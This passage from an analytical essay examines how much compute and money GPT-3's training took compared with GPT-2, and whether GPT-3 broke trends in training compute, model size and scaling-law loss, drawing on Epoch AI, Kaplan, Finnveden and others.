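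Even 1.41 may be too high. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, and the 32-gigabyte version went on sale in March 2018. The TPU v3 also dates from 2018, so GPT-3's chips were no newer than GPT-2's. NVIDIA released the V100's successor, the A100, only two weeks before the GPT-3 paper. The longer trend also misses some sudden improvements because it tracks 32-bit calculations, and chips can perform many more operations a second with the shorter numbers that developers now use for training. According to figures in Cottier and colleagues, the V100 delivered 3.3 times as many 16-bit operations per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That gain took under two years, but GPT-2 had already benefited from similar hardware.

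Nobody outside OpenAI knows the utilization in either run. If it rose from 30 to 50 percent, the ends of the usual range, better use of the chips would have contributed a factor of 1.67, and with cheaper hardware also counted, spending would have risen about 50-fold. If it fell from 50 to 30 percent, spending would have risen nearly 140-fold. A large rise in utilization seems unlikely, because a model too large for one chip is harder to run efficiently.

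### What the two runs cost

OpenAI has never published what it paid for GPT-2. In 2019 Synced put the rental cost at $256 an hour, and at that rate the 168 hours Karpathy reported would have cost about $43,000. This is the best figure there is, but it covers only the final training run and assumes that OpenAI paid the list price. It also relies on Karpathy's account alone for the length of the run, which he gave seven years later.

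Outsiders at the time estimated that training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to $12 million. Such estimates can differ by a factor of two or more even when they agree on the amount of compute, because they can assume different rental prices and different chip utilization. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35 percent of that peak, the utilization Epoch AI assumes for all models, GPT-3 would have needed about 2 million hours of V100 time. A $5 million total then implies a rental price of $2.50 an hour, and a $12 million total implies $6. At 20 percent utilization, the run would have taken 3.5 million hours, and the same totals imply $1.43 and $3.44 an hour.

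Rental prices also include the cloud company's profit, which makes them a sort of upper limit. Large customers often negotiate much lower prices than the public ones. Cottier and colleagues therefore prefer to start from the hardware's purchase price and count only the value the chips lose during a training run. They call this the amortized cost, and then add the cost of electricity.

A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018, or about $24,000 with its share of the server and the network. Its value then fell by about 28 percent a year as better chips came out, to about $14,500 by early 2020. At that point, each hour of use took a little over 50 cents off its value. Training GPT-3 took 2 million to 3.5 million GPU-hours, so the hardware lost roughly $1.1 million to $1.9 million in value.

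Cottier and colleagues' own figure for GPT-3 is higher, at about $4 million for hardware, because it covers the model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and smaller versions. They assume that development as a whole takes 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, which puts the final run at about $1.8 million. Staff costs are extra. In the four large models they studied closely, including GPT-3, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs, so $4 million of hardware would mean a total of roughly $6 million to $8.5 million.

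These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four. Cottier and colleagues could check theirs against OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size that Meta trained to try to replicate it. Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or nearly $2 million. The amortized method gave only $700,000, while cloud prices gave $1.5 million. If the amortized method underestimates GPT-3's cost by the same proportion, the final run cost about $5 million, which is the bottom of the range from 2020. A cost between $2 million and $5 million seems most likely, and $12 million looks too high for a single run.

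Comparing GPT-3's amortized cost with GPT-2's rental cost would understate the increase. Using rental prices for both gives an increase of 120 to 280 times, while compute and hardware trends suggest about 80 times. These estimates are rough enough that we can say only that spending on the final training run rose roughly a hundredfold.

### Where the money came from

A hundredfold increase was possible mainly because GPT-2 had cost so little. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the median AI researcher or engineer cost $330,000 a year, including shares and overheads. GPT-2's final training run cost about as much as employing one such person for seven weeks. A company with a staff of these researchers could clearly have spent more on computing. Researchers use the term "spending overhang" for the gap between what developers could afford to spend on a training run and what they do spend.

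OpenAI also became much richer between the two models. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2, it set up OpenAI LP, a company that the nonprofit controlled but that could take money from investors. OpenAI called the company "capped-profit" because the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. It said it made the change because it needed to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, much of it in computing.

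Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing. *Report on frontier model training* also gives $1 billion as the sum OpenAI raised in 2019. GPT-3 was an enormous jump compared with OpenAI's earlier spending, but even at $12 million, its final run would have used only 1.2 percent of that money.

The machine was harder to obtain. Cottier and colleagues find that buying the hardware for a large training run costs 10 to 100 times as much as the run, because the chips keep most of their value and are then used for other work. OpenAI paid to use GPT-3's chips for weeks or months, but somebody first had to buy them, put them in one place and connect them.

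In May 2020, nine days before the GPT-3 paper appeared, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and a fast network between the servers. If the GPUs were all V100s, the chips, servers and network would have cost about $240 million at 2018 prices. Brown and colleagues state only that they used part of a "high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", which was probably this one. At 35 percent utilization, the full machine could have trained GPT-3 in eight or nine days and GPT-2 in less than two hours.

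### Fitting the model onto the chips

Besides money and chips, training GPT-3 required software to divide the model among the chips. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, and a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. During training, each parameter also needs a gradient, which gives the direction of its next adjustment, and two running averages of earlier gradients. That brings the total to at least 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 44 V100s before storing any intermediate results of the calculation. GPT-2's parameters take up only 3 gigabytes, and they fit on one chip even with the gradients and averages.

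GPT-3 was too large to fit on one chip, so OpenAI split the model across chips, a method called model parallelism. The more usual method gives each chip a copy of the whole model and a different batch of text, which requires the model to fit on one chip. OpenAI put different layers on different chips, and within a layer, several chips each computed part of the same matrix multiplication. The chips had to exchange results constantly, which is why the network mattered so much. OpenAI chose GPT-3's exact dimensions partly so that the work would divide evenly among them.

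NVIDIA had shown that this was practical with Megatron-LM in 2019, and Microsoft built on the same approach for Turing-NLG. At OpenAI, Rewon Child and Mark Chen developed an early version of the company's own method. Prafulla Dhariwal worked out how to train in 16-bit numbers to save memory, and six engineers are credited with getting the clusters to run the largest models efficiently. This engineering let OpenAI spend the money on one large model. It is part of the jump in inputs rather than a shift in method, because it didn't by itself make each parameter or operation more useful.

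### One large step

The closest thing to a first-hand account of the decision is the list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper. It names Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as an early advocate of scaling up models of this kind. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a very large model would keep improving, and with using their scaling laws to help choose the amounts of data and parameters. Dario Amodei designed and led the research. The people who wrote the list had turned out to be right, and they left out whatever arguments there were inside the company about the risk. But the list shows that OpenAI expected the extra compute to produce results before it spent the money.

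That expectation was far from universal. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who took this as a sign that making models larger by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

But a doubling is a poor test of that. With an exponent of about 0.05, close to what OpenAI measured for language models, twice the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, and a small difference in training data or method could hide the gain. The 21 percent from a hundredfold increase is much harder to miss. Small steps are also expensive. If OpenAI had started at GPT-2's size and doubled the parameters each time, training every model on 300 billion tokens, the intermediate models would together have cost about as much as GPT-3.

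OpenAI did train some models in between but spaced them further apart. GPT-3 also has seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Together they took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, only 14 percent of the compute of the main run. Brown and colleagues don't give the training order. If OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter version before the full model, it had already trained a model nearly nine times the size of GPT-2 when it committed to the full one, and the last step was a factor of 14 in compute.

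## GPT-3 against the trend in training compute

Training compute was already growing fast before GPT-3, so part of the hundredfold rise from GPT-2 would have come anyway. Estimates of that growth range from about threefold to more than tenfold a year, depending on which models are included, and the choice of starting point matters even more. GPT-3 arrived roughly one to three years early if the trend is projected from GPT-2, but more than two years late if it is projected from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program whose training run was the largest in any field of AI at the time.

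### OpenAI's trend and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known trend came from OpenAI itself. *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5-fold growth a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10. The series runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero, which used about 300,000 times as much compute.

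OpenAI counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated them from the chips used and the training time, usually assuming 33 percent utilization. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters across a 300,000-fold range. The small sample matters more, because it had only 15 systems and AlphaGo Zero was far above the others.

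The trend had more or less stopped already when OpenAI warned against being confident that it would stop soon. Alex Lyzhov added later experiments to OpenAI's graph in a note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). He found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times between 2015 and 2018. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that, on his figures, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, and compute would have grown more than 500-fold in that time if it had kept doubling every 3.4 months. In Sevilla and colleagues' own dataset, GPT-3 didn't set a record, because no system exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute until August 2021.

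Lyzhov also calculated that in April 2021 a training run would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to OpenAI's trend line, and would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. By then the line had risen for another ten months since GPT-3's release. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also titled *AI and Compute*, put the line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day GPT-3 was released. GPT-3 took 3,640, or 5.5 times less, a level the line had reached about eight months earlier.

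GPT-3 fell short of Lohn and Musser's trend line by a factor of 5.5, but short of the projection from AlphaGo Zero by a factor of several hundred, because the two calculations start from different points. Traced back to October 2017, Lohn and Musser's line is below 40 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero had used well over a thousand. A projection from AlphaGo Zero, the record holder, would therefore have been far too high even if the trend among other models had continued.

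Lohn and Musser nevertheless write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. Their own numbers don't really support this. They give a 600,000-fold increase between the two models, which over 92 months is a doubling every 4.8 months.

Whether OpenAI's trend had held could also depend on the estimate for a single system. A reader of Lyzhov's note pointed to an earlier calculation for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The result was 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times GPT-3's compute, and with that figure the trend appeared roughly on track. Lyzhov replied that the calculation had counted the full 14 days of training for each of 600 versions of the program, although most of them had probably trained for only part of that time. He estimated 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Two years later another reader reduced his estimate to 6 × 10²²,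 because Lyzhov had mixed up TPU chips and TPU boards. The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest.

Sevilla and colleagues quote outside estimates of what the biggest runs cost: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They treat these as rough, and the AlphaGo Zero figure looks too high next to GPT-3's, since the two runs used similar amounts of compute and would have cost about the same at equal prices. Either way, DeepMind paid for a run of about GPT-3's size more than two years before OpenAI did.

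AlphaGo Zero is an unusual comparison for a language model, though. Epoch AI excludes it and AlphaGo Master from some of its trends because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. That is a good reason not to compare what the networks learned, but it matters less when comparing how much developers were willing to spend on one training run, because DeepMind had to pay for the simulated games too.

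### All notable models, and the largest ones

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The choice was more subjective for models from 2020 onward. Training compute doubled roughly every 21 months until about 2010 and every 5.7 months after that. The later rate is about 4.3-fold a year, much slower than OpenAI's trend.

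The two analyses roughly agree on the overlapping years. For September 2012 to December 2017, the period OpenAI had covered, Sevilla and colleagues find that compute doubled every 3.7 months. Growth then slowed to a doubling every 4.5 months. They prefer to describe this as two trends. Compute for most models kept growing much as before, while from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few large companies trained models that used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the rest. Compute for these large-scale models doubled only every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year.

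Sevilla and colleagues attribute the large-scale models to "a drastic departure in funding". On this account there was a jump in investment, but it came with AlphaGo, over four years before GPT-3. Their fitted line starts at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2015 and doubles every 9.9 months, reaching 2.1 × 10²³ by May 2020. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times that amount, whereas GPT-2 used about one twenty-sixth of the line's value for February 2019. So between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI raised its language models to a scale that other developers were already using elsewhere.

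The main fit behind this account uses only 16 large-scale models, including GPT-3, which therefore helps determine the line. Sevilla and colleagues picked the models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. Looser thresholds add up to a dozen borderline models to the large-scale group but give similar doubling times, between 10.7 and 11.6 months, so the slow growth at the top doesn't depend on exactly where the boundary lies. It does depend on two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Among models that set a record for compute after 2016, a steady exponential accounts for 66 percent of the variation with the two programs included and 93 percent without them.

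Epoch AI, where several of the same people work, replaced this scheme in its 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*. The update had 333 estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier study. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, instead of searching for a separate group. Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year for all notable models and 5.3-fold for frontier models.

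Growth in training compute at the frontier also slowed, most likely around 2018. Growth since then is best described as 4.2-fold a year without the two Go programs, or 3.3-fold with them. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so compute could grow quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, after which developers needed large dedicated clusters. GPT-3 roughly fits this explanation, since it used about 30 times that much compute on a cluster Microsoft had built for the purpose, but Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation. Sevilla and colleagues list the global chip shortage as another possible cause of slow growth, but it began only in 2020 and can't explain the slowdown before GPT-3.

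The fits that run to 2024 are poorly suited to judging whether GPT-3 was a surprise, because they include models that nobody had in 2020. Epoch AI therefore repeated the calculation with data that stopped at GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. Over the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, these rates give an increase of between 4 and 11 times. A forecaster who applied them to GPT-2 would have underestimated GPT-3's training compute by a factor of at least ten.

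Newer data have not changed these rates much. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported 4.4-fold growth a year for notable models in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold growth a year since 2020 for the largest language models, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six.

### Language models catching up

Training compute grew much faster for language models alone, rising 9.5-fold a year for notable models between June 2017 and May 2024. Epoch AI starts this series in June 2017, when the paper that introduced the transformer appeared, because it had only 21 estimates for earlier notable language models. A single exponential fitted to the ten largest language models at each date gives almost the same rate, 10-fold a year.

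However, that single exponential fits the ten largest poorly. Epoch AI gets a much better fit by letting the trend change once, and the best date for the change is June 2020, just after GPT-3 came out. If the line can bend but not jump (a kink), growth afterwards is 5.0-fold a year. Growth before the kink must then have been faster than 10-fold a year, because the 10-fold figure averages the two periods. If the line can also jump to a new level (a discontinuity), growth afterwards is 6.7-fold a year.

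A kink would mean that compute for language models had been growing extremely fast and then slowed, so a very large model like GPT-3 was roughly what the earlier trend would have produced by 2020. A discontinuity would mean that the whole level of compute shifted around 2020. Epoch AI compares the fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls when a curve fits the data better and rises with each extra adjustable number.

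| Fit to the ten largest language models | BIC (lower is better) | Cross-validation error (lower is better) | Growth after mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 151.2 | 0.51 | 10.0-fold a year |
| Kink | 136.3 | 0.42 | 5.0-fold a year |
| Discontinuity | 135.7 | 0.44 | 6.7-fold a year |

The 15-point difference in BIC between the single exponential and the kink translates roughly into odds of well over 1,000 to 1 in favor of some change in the trend. The 0.6-point difference between the kink and the discontinuity translates into odds of only about 4 to 3, and cross-validation, which tests each curve on data left out of the fitting, ranks those two in the opposite order by a small margin. The data are therefore insufficient to choose between them. They are also insufficient to attribute the change to GPT-3 specifically, since the 90 percent interval for its date runs from April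 2019 to December 2021 with a kink and is even wider with a discontinuity.

Epoch AI tentatively explains the pattern as catch-up growth. Language models started with little compute, became popular, and scaled up quickly until they used as much compute as the largest models elsewhere in AI. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier. This explanation would predict the slowdown to about fivefold growth, although Epoch AI notes that growth of up to sevenfold would also fit the evidence.

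Most of the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 only brought OpenAI's language models level with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, then AlphaGo Zero had used about 78 times as much as GPT-2. That factor of 78 is more than nine-tenths of the 116-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI wasn't the first to catch up, because Google's chatbot Meena had passed 10²³ FLOP in January 2020.

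There is weak evidence of the same thing within OpenAI. The training compute of its flagship GPT models grew 10.9-fold a year, while the compute of its top models of all kinds grew only 5.3-fold. The first rate comes from just five models, and its confidence interval runs from 4-fold to 63-fold.

Catch-up growth explains where the fast rise ended. It doesn't explain why so much of the rise came in one step by OpenAI, or why language models had been so small until then. The level they caught up with was only the most compute anybody had yet paid for, so OpenAI could have stopped well short of it or gone far beyond it.

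### How many years ahead

With a growth rate and a starting point, it takes one line to work out how early GPT-3 came. If compute normally grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g to the power T in T years. The time that a step would normally take is the T at which this equals the step, or ln(step) / ln(g). The time that had actually passed then has to come off:

years ahead = ln(step) / ln(yearly growth) − years elapsed

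If training compute rose exactly 100-fold in 1.25 years and the trend was 10-fold growth per year, GPT-3 came 4.61 / 2.30 − 1.25 = 0.75 years ahead of the trend. The lead is 1.6 years if the trend was fivefold growth per year, and 2.1 years if it was fourfold. The best estimate of the ratio between GPT-2's and GPT-3's training compute, 116, gives slightly longer leads. The table repeats the calculation from other starting points, with negative numbers where GPT-3 came later than the trend.

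| Starting point | Step to GPT-3 | Years elapsed | Years ahead at 10-fold growth | At fivefold | At fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 116 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| T5-11B (October 2019) | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Meena (January 2020) | 1.7 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 1.5 | 2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.3 |

Using Epoch AI's growth rates from data before GPT-3 widens the range for the first row. GPT-3 was 1.2 years ahead of GPT-2's trend if compute grew 6.9-fold a year, and 2.8 years ahead if it grew 3.2-fold. The uncertainty about GPT-2's compute matters about as much. At fivefold annual growth, GPT-3 was 1.0 year ahead if it used 40 times as much compute as GPT-2, and 2.4 years ahead if it used 350 times as much.

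GPT-3's training compute was on trend when measured from Meena, which had used the most compute of any earlier language model. Lyzhov estimated Meena's compute at 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 30 days of training on 2,048 TPU cores at 33 percent utilization. Even if Meena used only slightly more than 10²³ FLOP, GPT-3 would have used about three times as much and been less than half a year ahead of fivefold annual growth.

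Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 shows how much OpenAI increased its training compute, and comparing it with Meena or T5-11B shows how much the field did. GPT-3 was at most about a year ahead of the field's trend.

No row comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, because at fivefold growth a year even a hundredfold step is less than three years of normal growth. From 1952 to 2010 compute grew more slowly, doubling every 21 months. At that rate the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have been about 11 years ahead of the trend, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity.

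Expressing the gap in years can also make a large investment look trivial. Fivefold annual growth predicts a 7.5-fold increase over fifteen months, so GPT-3 used about 15 times as much compute as a forecast from GPT-2 would have given. That gap equals 1.7 years of growth, which may be a small surprise to someone planning research, but someone approving the budget would face a bill 15 times larger than expected.

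### The missing mid-sized models

GPT-3 looks more exceptional by parameter count, though how exceptional again depends on the trend used. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compiles the sizes of 238 notable models from all fields of AI. Until 2018, parameter counts doubled about every 39 months, and the 117-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 put GPT-3 about 21 years ahead of that trend. From 2018 to 2022 they doubled every 4.2 months, and measured against that rate GPT-3 was only 1.2 years ahead. But GPT-3 and the giant models that followed it account for much of the faster rate.

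Villalobos and colleagues think the later data may form two groups. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters kept growing, doubling in size every eight months, while those with more than 70 billion showed no clear growth. Almost no models fell in between, a range the researchers call the parameter gap. GPT-3 was the first language model above this gap.

To see whether chance could have produced the gap, they assumed that model size follows an exponential trend with random scatter, and simulated the whole dataset 10,000 times using the actual publication dates. In each simulation they measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone it was 1 in 50, which is probably the fairer figure, since the gap is mostly in language models. Some models did fall within the gap. Anthropic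 had a model with 52 billion parameters that didn't meet the criteria for the dataset, and some developers had trained smaller versions of their largest models in that range.

One explanation concerns hardware. A server with 8 or 16 GPUs could hold about 20 billion parameters during training. Training a larger model took a lot of engineering, because it had to be spread across several servers with slower connections between them. A model of 30 billion parameters needed this work as much as one of 200 billion, so developers who did it had good reason to go well past the threshold. Villalobos and colleagues are confident that the threshold exists, but not that crossing it is hard enough to explain the gap. The developers they wrote to hadn't mentioned it as a major factor in their decisions about size, though one group, EleutherAI, gave a related reason for stopping at 20 billion parameters,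 which was that a model of that size could run on a single GPU once trained.

They find GPT-3 itself the best-supported explanation for the gap in model sizes. It was ten times larger than any earlier language model and had shown that scale worked. Beating it at generating text required a model of similar size or a better method, and a model of 40 billion parameters would have been expensive without setting a record. The models above the gap fit this explanation, since most were notable for the best text generation in English or Chinese. Those below it were mostly built for other purposes, such as generating Arabic or Japanese text, or for testing new techniques.

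But if this is right, a gap should follow every large jump in size. The dataset has about four tenfold jumps among language models. Word2Vec, a system for representing words, was also ten times larger than its predecessors, but no gap followed it. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that 2020 was different because the jump also greatly raised training costs and researchers had come to take scaling laws seriously.

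Both explanations may be partly true, and neither requires a change in the returns to compute. If rivals did skip the middle sizes to compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's unusual investment also led other developers to spend more. The gap in model sizes narrowed from a factor of ten when GPT-3 came out to about 3.5 after EleutherAI released its 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022.

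## What the extra compute bought

GPT-3 performed about as well as the scaling curve from smaller models predicted, and perhaps slightly worse. OpenAI had published that curve in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, which used roughly 270 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the curve. If the returns to compute had jumped between those two scales, GPT-3's loss would have been far below the prediction.

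### The law from January 2020

To find the curve, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. They used WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text with 23 billion tokens. They also varied the amount of text, the depth and width of the network, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. A standard run made 250,000 adjustments, each using about half a million tokens. By the usual rule, such a run took about 14 petaflop/s-days for the largest model.

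The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. What mattered was the amount of each input. As long as the other inputs weren't holding the model back, loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute. Doubling the parameters, for example, lowered the loss by about 5 percent. For compute, the law was:

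L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is the least compute, in petaflop/s-days, needed to reach the loss L, assuming the best model size and small batches. The raw data, with a fixed batch size, gave an exponent of 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues recommended the corrected version for predictions. Their separate formula for how loss depends on model size and the number of training steps implied an exponent of 0.054, close to the one they fitted directly. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, though they left one-layer networks out of the fit because those didn't follow it.

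Nobody had a theory that explained the law, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that this made it hard to say when to trust it. Under their law, a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and increase the data only slowly. Eventually the model would have too little data to keep improving at the rate the law predicts. They calculated that the law would have to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so it was already close to that point. They expected the curve to flatten there, which would mean smaller returns from extra compute.

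### GPT-3 against the law

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for all eight sizes of GPT-3, plus six tiny models with as few as 100,000 parameters. Each model's curve shows its loss throughout training, falling steeply at first and then levelling off as the model reaches the limits of its size. Small models do best with little compute, and larger ones overtake them as compute increases. The lower edge of the curves therefore shows the best loss for each amount of compute, and this edge should follow a power law. The line on the graph is L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is loss and C is compute. Brown and colleagues report that the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure".

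The constants in that line differ a little from those of January, and GPT-3's own results may have influenced it. The January law is the more independent test, since no model above 1.5 billion parameters went into it. Both give similar predictions:

| Training run | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss predicted by the January law | Loss on the GPT-3 paper's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard run behind the January law | 14 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
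| GPT-2's compute | 31 (estimate) | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3's compute | 3,640 | 1.76 | 1.73 |

Loss should fall by 21 percent between GPT-2's compute and GPT-3's under the January law, and by 20 percent under the later line. Both predictions assume efficient use of compute. GPT-2 was small for its compute, and the law for parameters implies that a model of its size could hardly reach a loss below 2.30 however long it trained. That would raise the expected improvement to about 23 percent.

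GPT-3's actual loss was about 1.80. This is an estimate, because the paper shows the loss as a curve on a graph. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, read the losses off one of the graphs and found that GPT-3 had used about six times the minimum compute that another of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas gives for the loss it reached. Working backwards through that formula gives 1.80, which is 2 percent above the January law's prediction and 4 percent above the later line's. The two lines predict that loss for roughly half to two-thirds of GPT-3's compute. A gap this small doesn't mean much, because the training text had changed since January, and the law's constants depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Repeating a run with different random starting values also changes the loss by about 0.02.

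A real jump in returns would be easy to tell apart from such errors. If the exponent had doubled to 0.10 just beyond the largest of the January models, GPT-3's loss would have been about 1.33. Even with an error of 0.1, the reconstructed figure would be far from that.

One test given to both models, the Penn Treebank, probably wasn't in GPT-3's training data, because it predates the modern internet. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on it, compared with GPT-2's 35.8. This means the loss fell 16 percent, from 3.58 to 3.02. That is a bit less than the law predicts, though the law was fitted to web pages and the Treebank is a different kind of text.

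### The part of the loss that compute can't remove

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a follow-up from OpenAI that appeared after GPT-3, calls this the irreducible loss and separates it from the rest:

L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, C₀ is a constant, and the second term is the reducible loss, which follows a power law. The same form fits models of images, video and mathematical problems.

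GPT-3's improvement looks larger when the irreducible part of the loss is subtracted. The predicted fall from 2.24 to 1.76 is 21 percent of the total loss, but it is 39 percent of the reducible loss if the irreducible part is 1.0, and 65 percent if it is 1.5. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the curves both ways in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and found that leaving out the irreducible part can also make the exponent look less than half as large as it is.

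Separating out the irreducible loss doesn't make GPT-3 a discontinuity, though. If the reducible loss follows a steady power law, the total loss on a log-log plot should gradually rise above a straight line as it approaches the irreducible loss. GPT-3's loss was slightly above the straight line, which may reflect constant returns near that limit, although such a small shortfall could have other causes.

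Smooth curves of this kind may be normal for such networks. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on random graphs, data with none of the statistical regularities that some theories use to explain scaling laws. The loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. Their models were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about models with 175 billion parameters, but it makes the smoothness of OpenAI's curve less surprising.

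### From loss to test scores

Few people outside the field care about loss itself, and it is a disputed measure of a model's abilities. Brown and colleagues therefore also averaged accuracy over 42 tests for each of their eight model sizes. The average rises steadily with size when the prompt contains no examples, and faster when it contains some. They caution that the average is a rough guide, not a rigorous benchmark.

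In that average, few-shot accuracy appears to improve faster towards the largest model, which could be a sign of rising returns. Finnveden found that much of this acceleration came from the choice of tests. Ten of the tests were arithmetic, compared with about 4.5 in the average category, and arithmetic improved very suddenly. When he gave each of the 11 categories equal weight, the acceleration was much weaker.

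Finnveden also switched from plotting scores against model size to plotting them against loss, on a logarithmic scale. Every version of GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than an efficient run would use for the small ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size and the trend across sizes was too shallow. He used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to translate loss into compute. To compare different tests, he rescaled each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1. On a test with two options, 75 percent correct would become about 0.5.

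On this plot, most categories improved at similar rates and in fairly straight lines, and GPT-3 was in line with its smaller versions. The three exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, which stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose abruptly, and a set of questions written to fool language models, which had barely begun to improve at GPT-3's size. Finnveden thought the sudden rises came from narrow tasks that are easy once a model has learned the trick. He also pointed out that a sudden increase in spending can cause sudden gains even on a steady trend, and said GPT-3 was arguably an example.

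The method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on tests, even if one is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly. Finnveden acknowledged this assumption and was comfortable with it. His finding also covers just eight models from one family, only one of which had more than 13 billion parameters.

Finnveden extended the trend lines and estimated that near-perfect scores on the tests would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. At least one test took a smaller increase. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short passage, GPT-3 scored 79.3 percent when given examples, while people score 95.6 percent. In 2023, OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 also benefited from three years of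 improvements in methods, which Finnveden had expected to make near-perfect scores possible sooner.

LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, is a useful check on the claim that scaling had stopped working. Turing-NLG used about twice Megatron-LM's compute and scored only 1.5 points higher. GPT-3 used about 20 times Turing-NLG's compute, or more than four doublings, and scored 76.2 percent without examples, against Turing-NLG's 68.0. That is 1.9 points per doubling, so the rate had hardly changed, and GPT-3's larger gain came mainly from OpenAI's larger increase in compute.

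With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent on the same test. Only the examples indicated that the answer had to be exactly one word. The same prompts lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. Prompting with examples is a new way of using a model and adds nothing to the cost of training, so it counts as a method shift. But it didn't help until OpenAI had built a large model.

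### What changed besides the size

Besides the banded attention and the longer input, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with larger batches, of up to 3.2 million tokens. The training text changed more. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the web and kept 570 gigabytes that resembled sources it already trusted. It removed near-duplicate documents, added the curated collections, and sampled the better sources more often. WebText2 made up about 4 percent of the available tokens but 22 percent of the tokens used in training.

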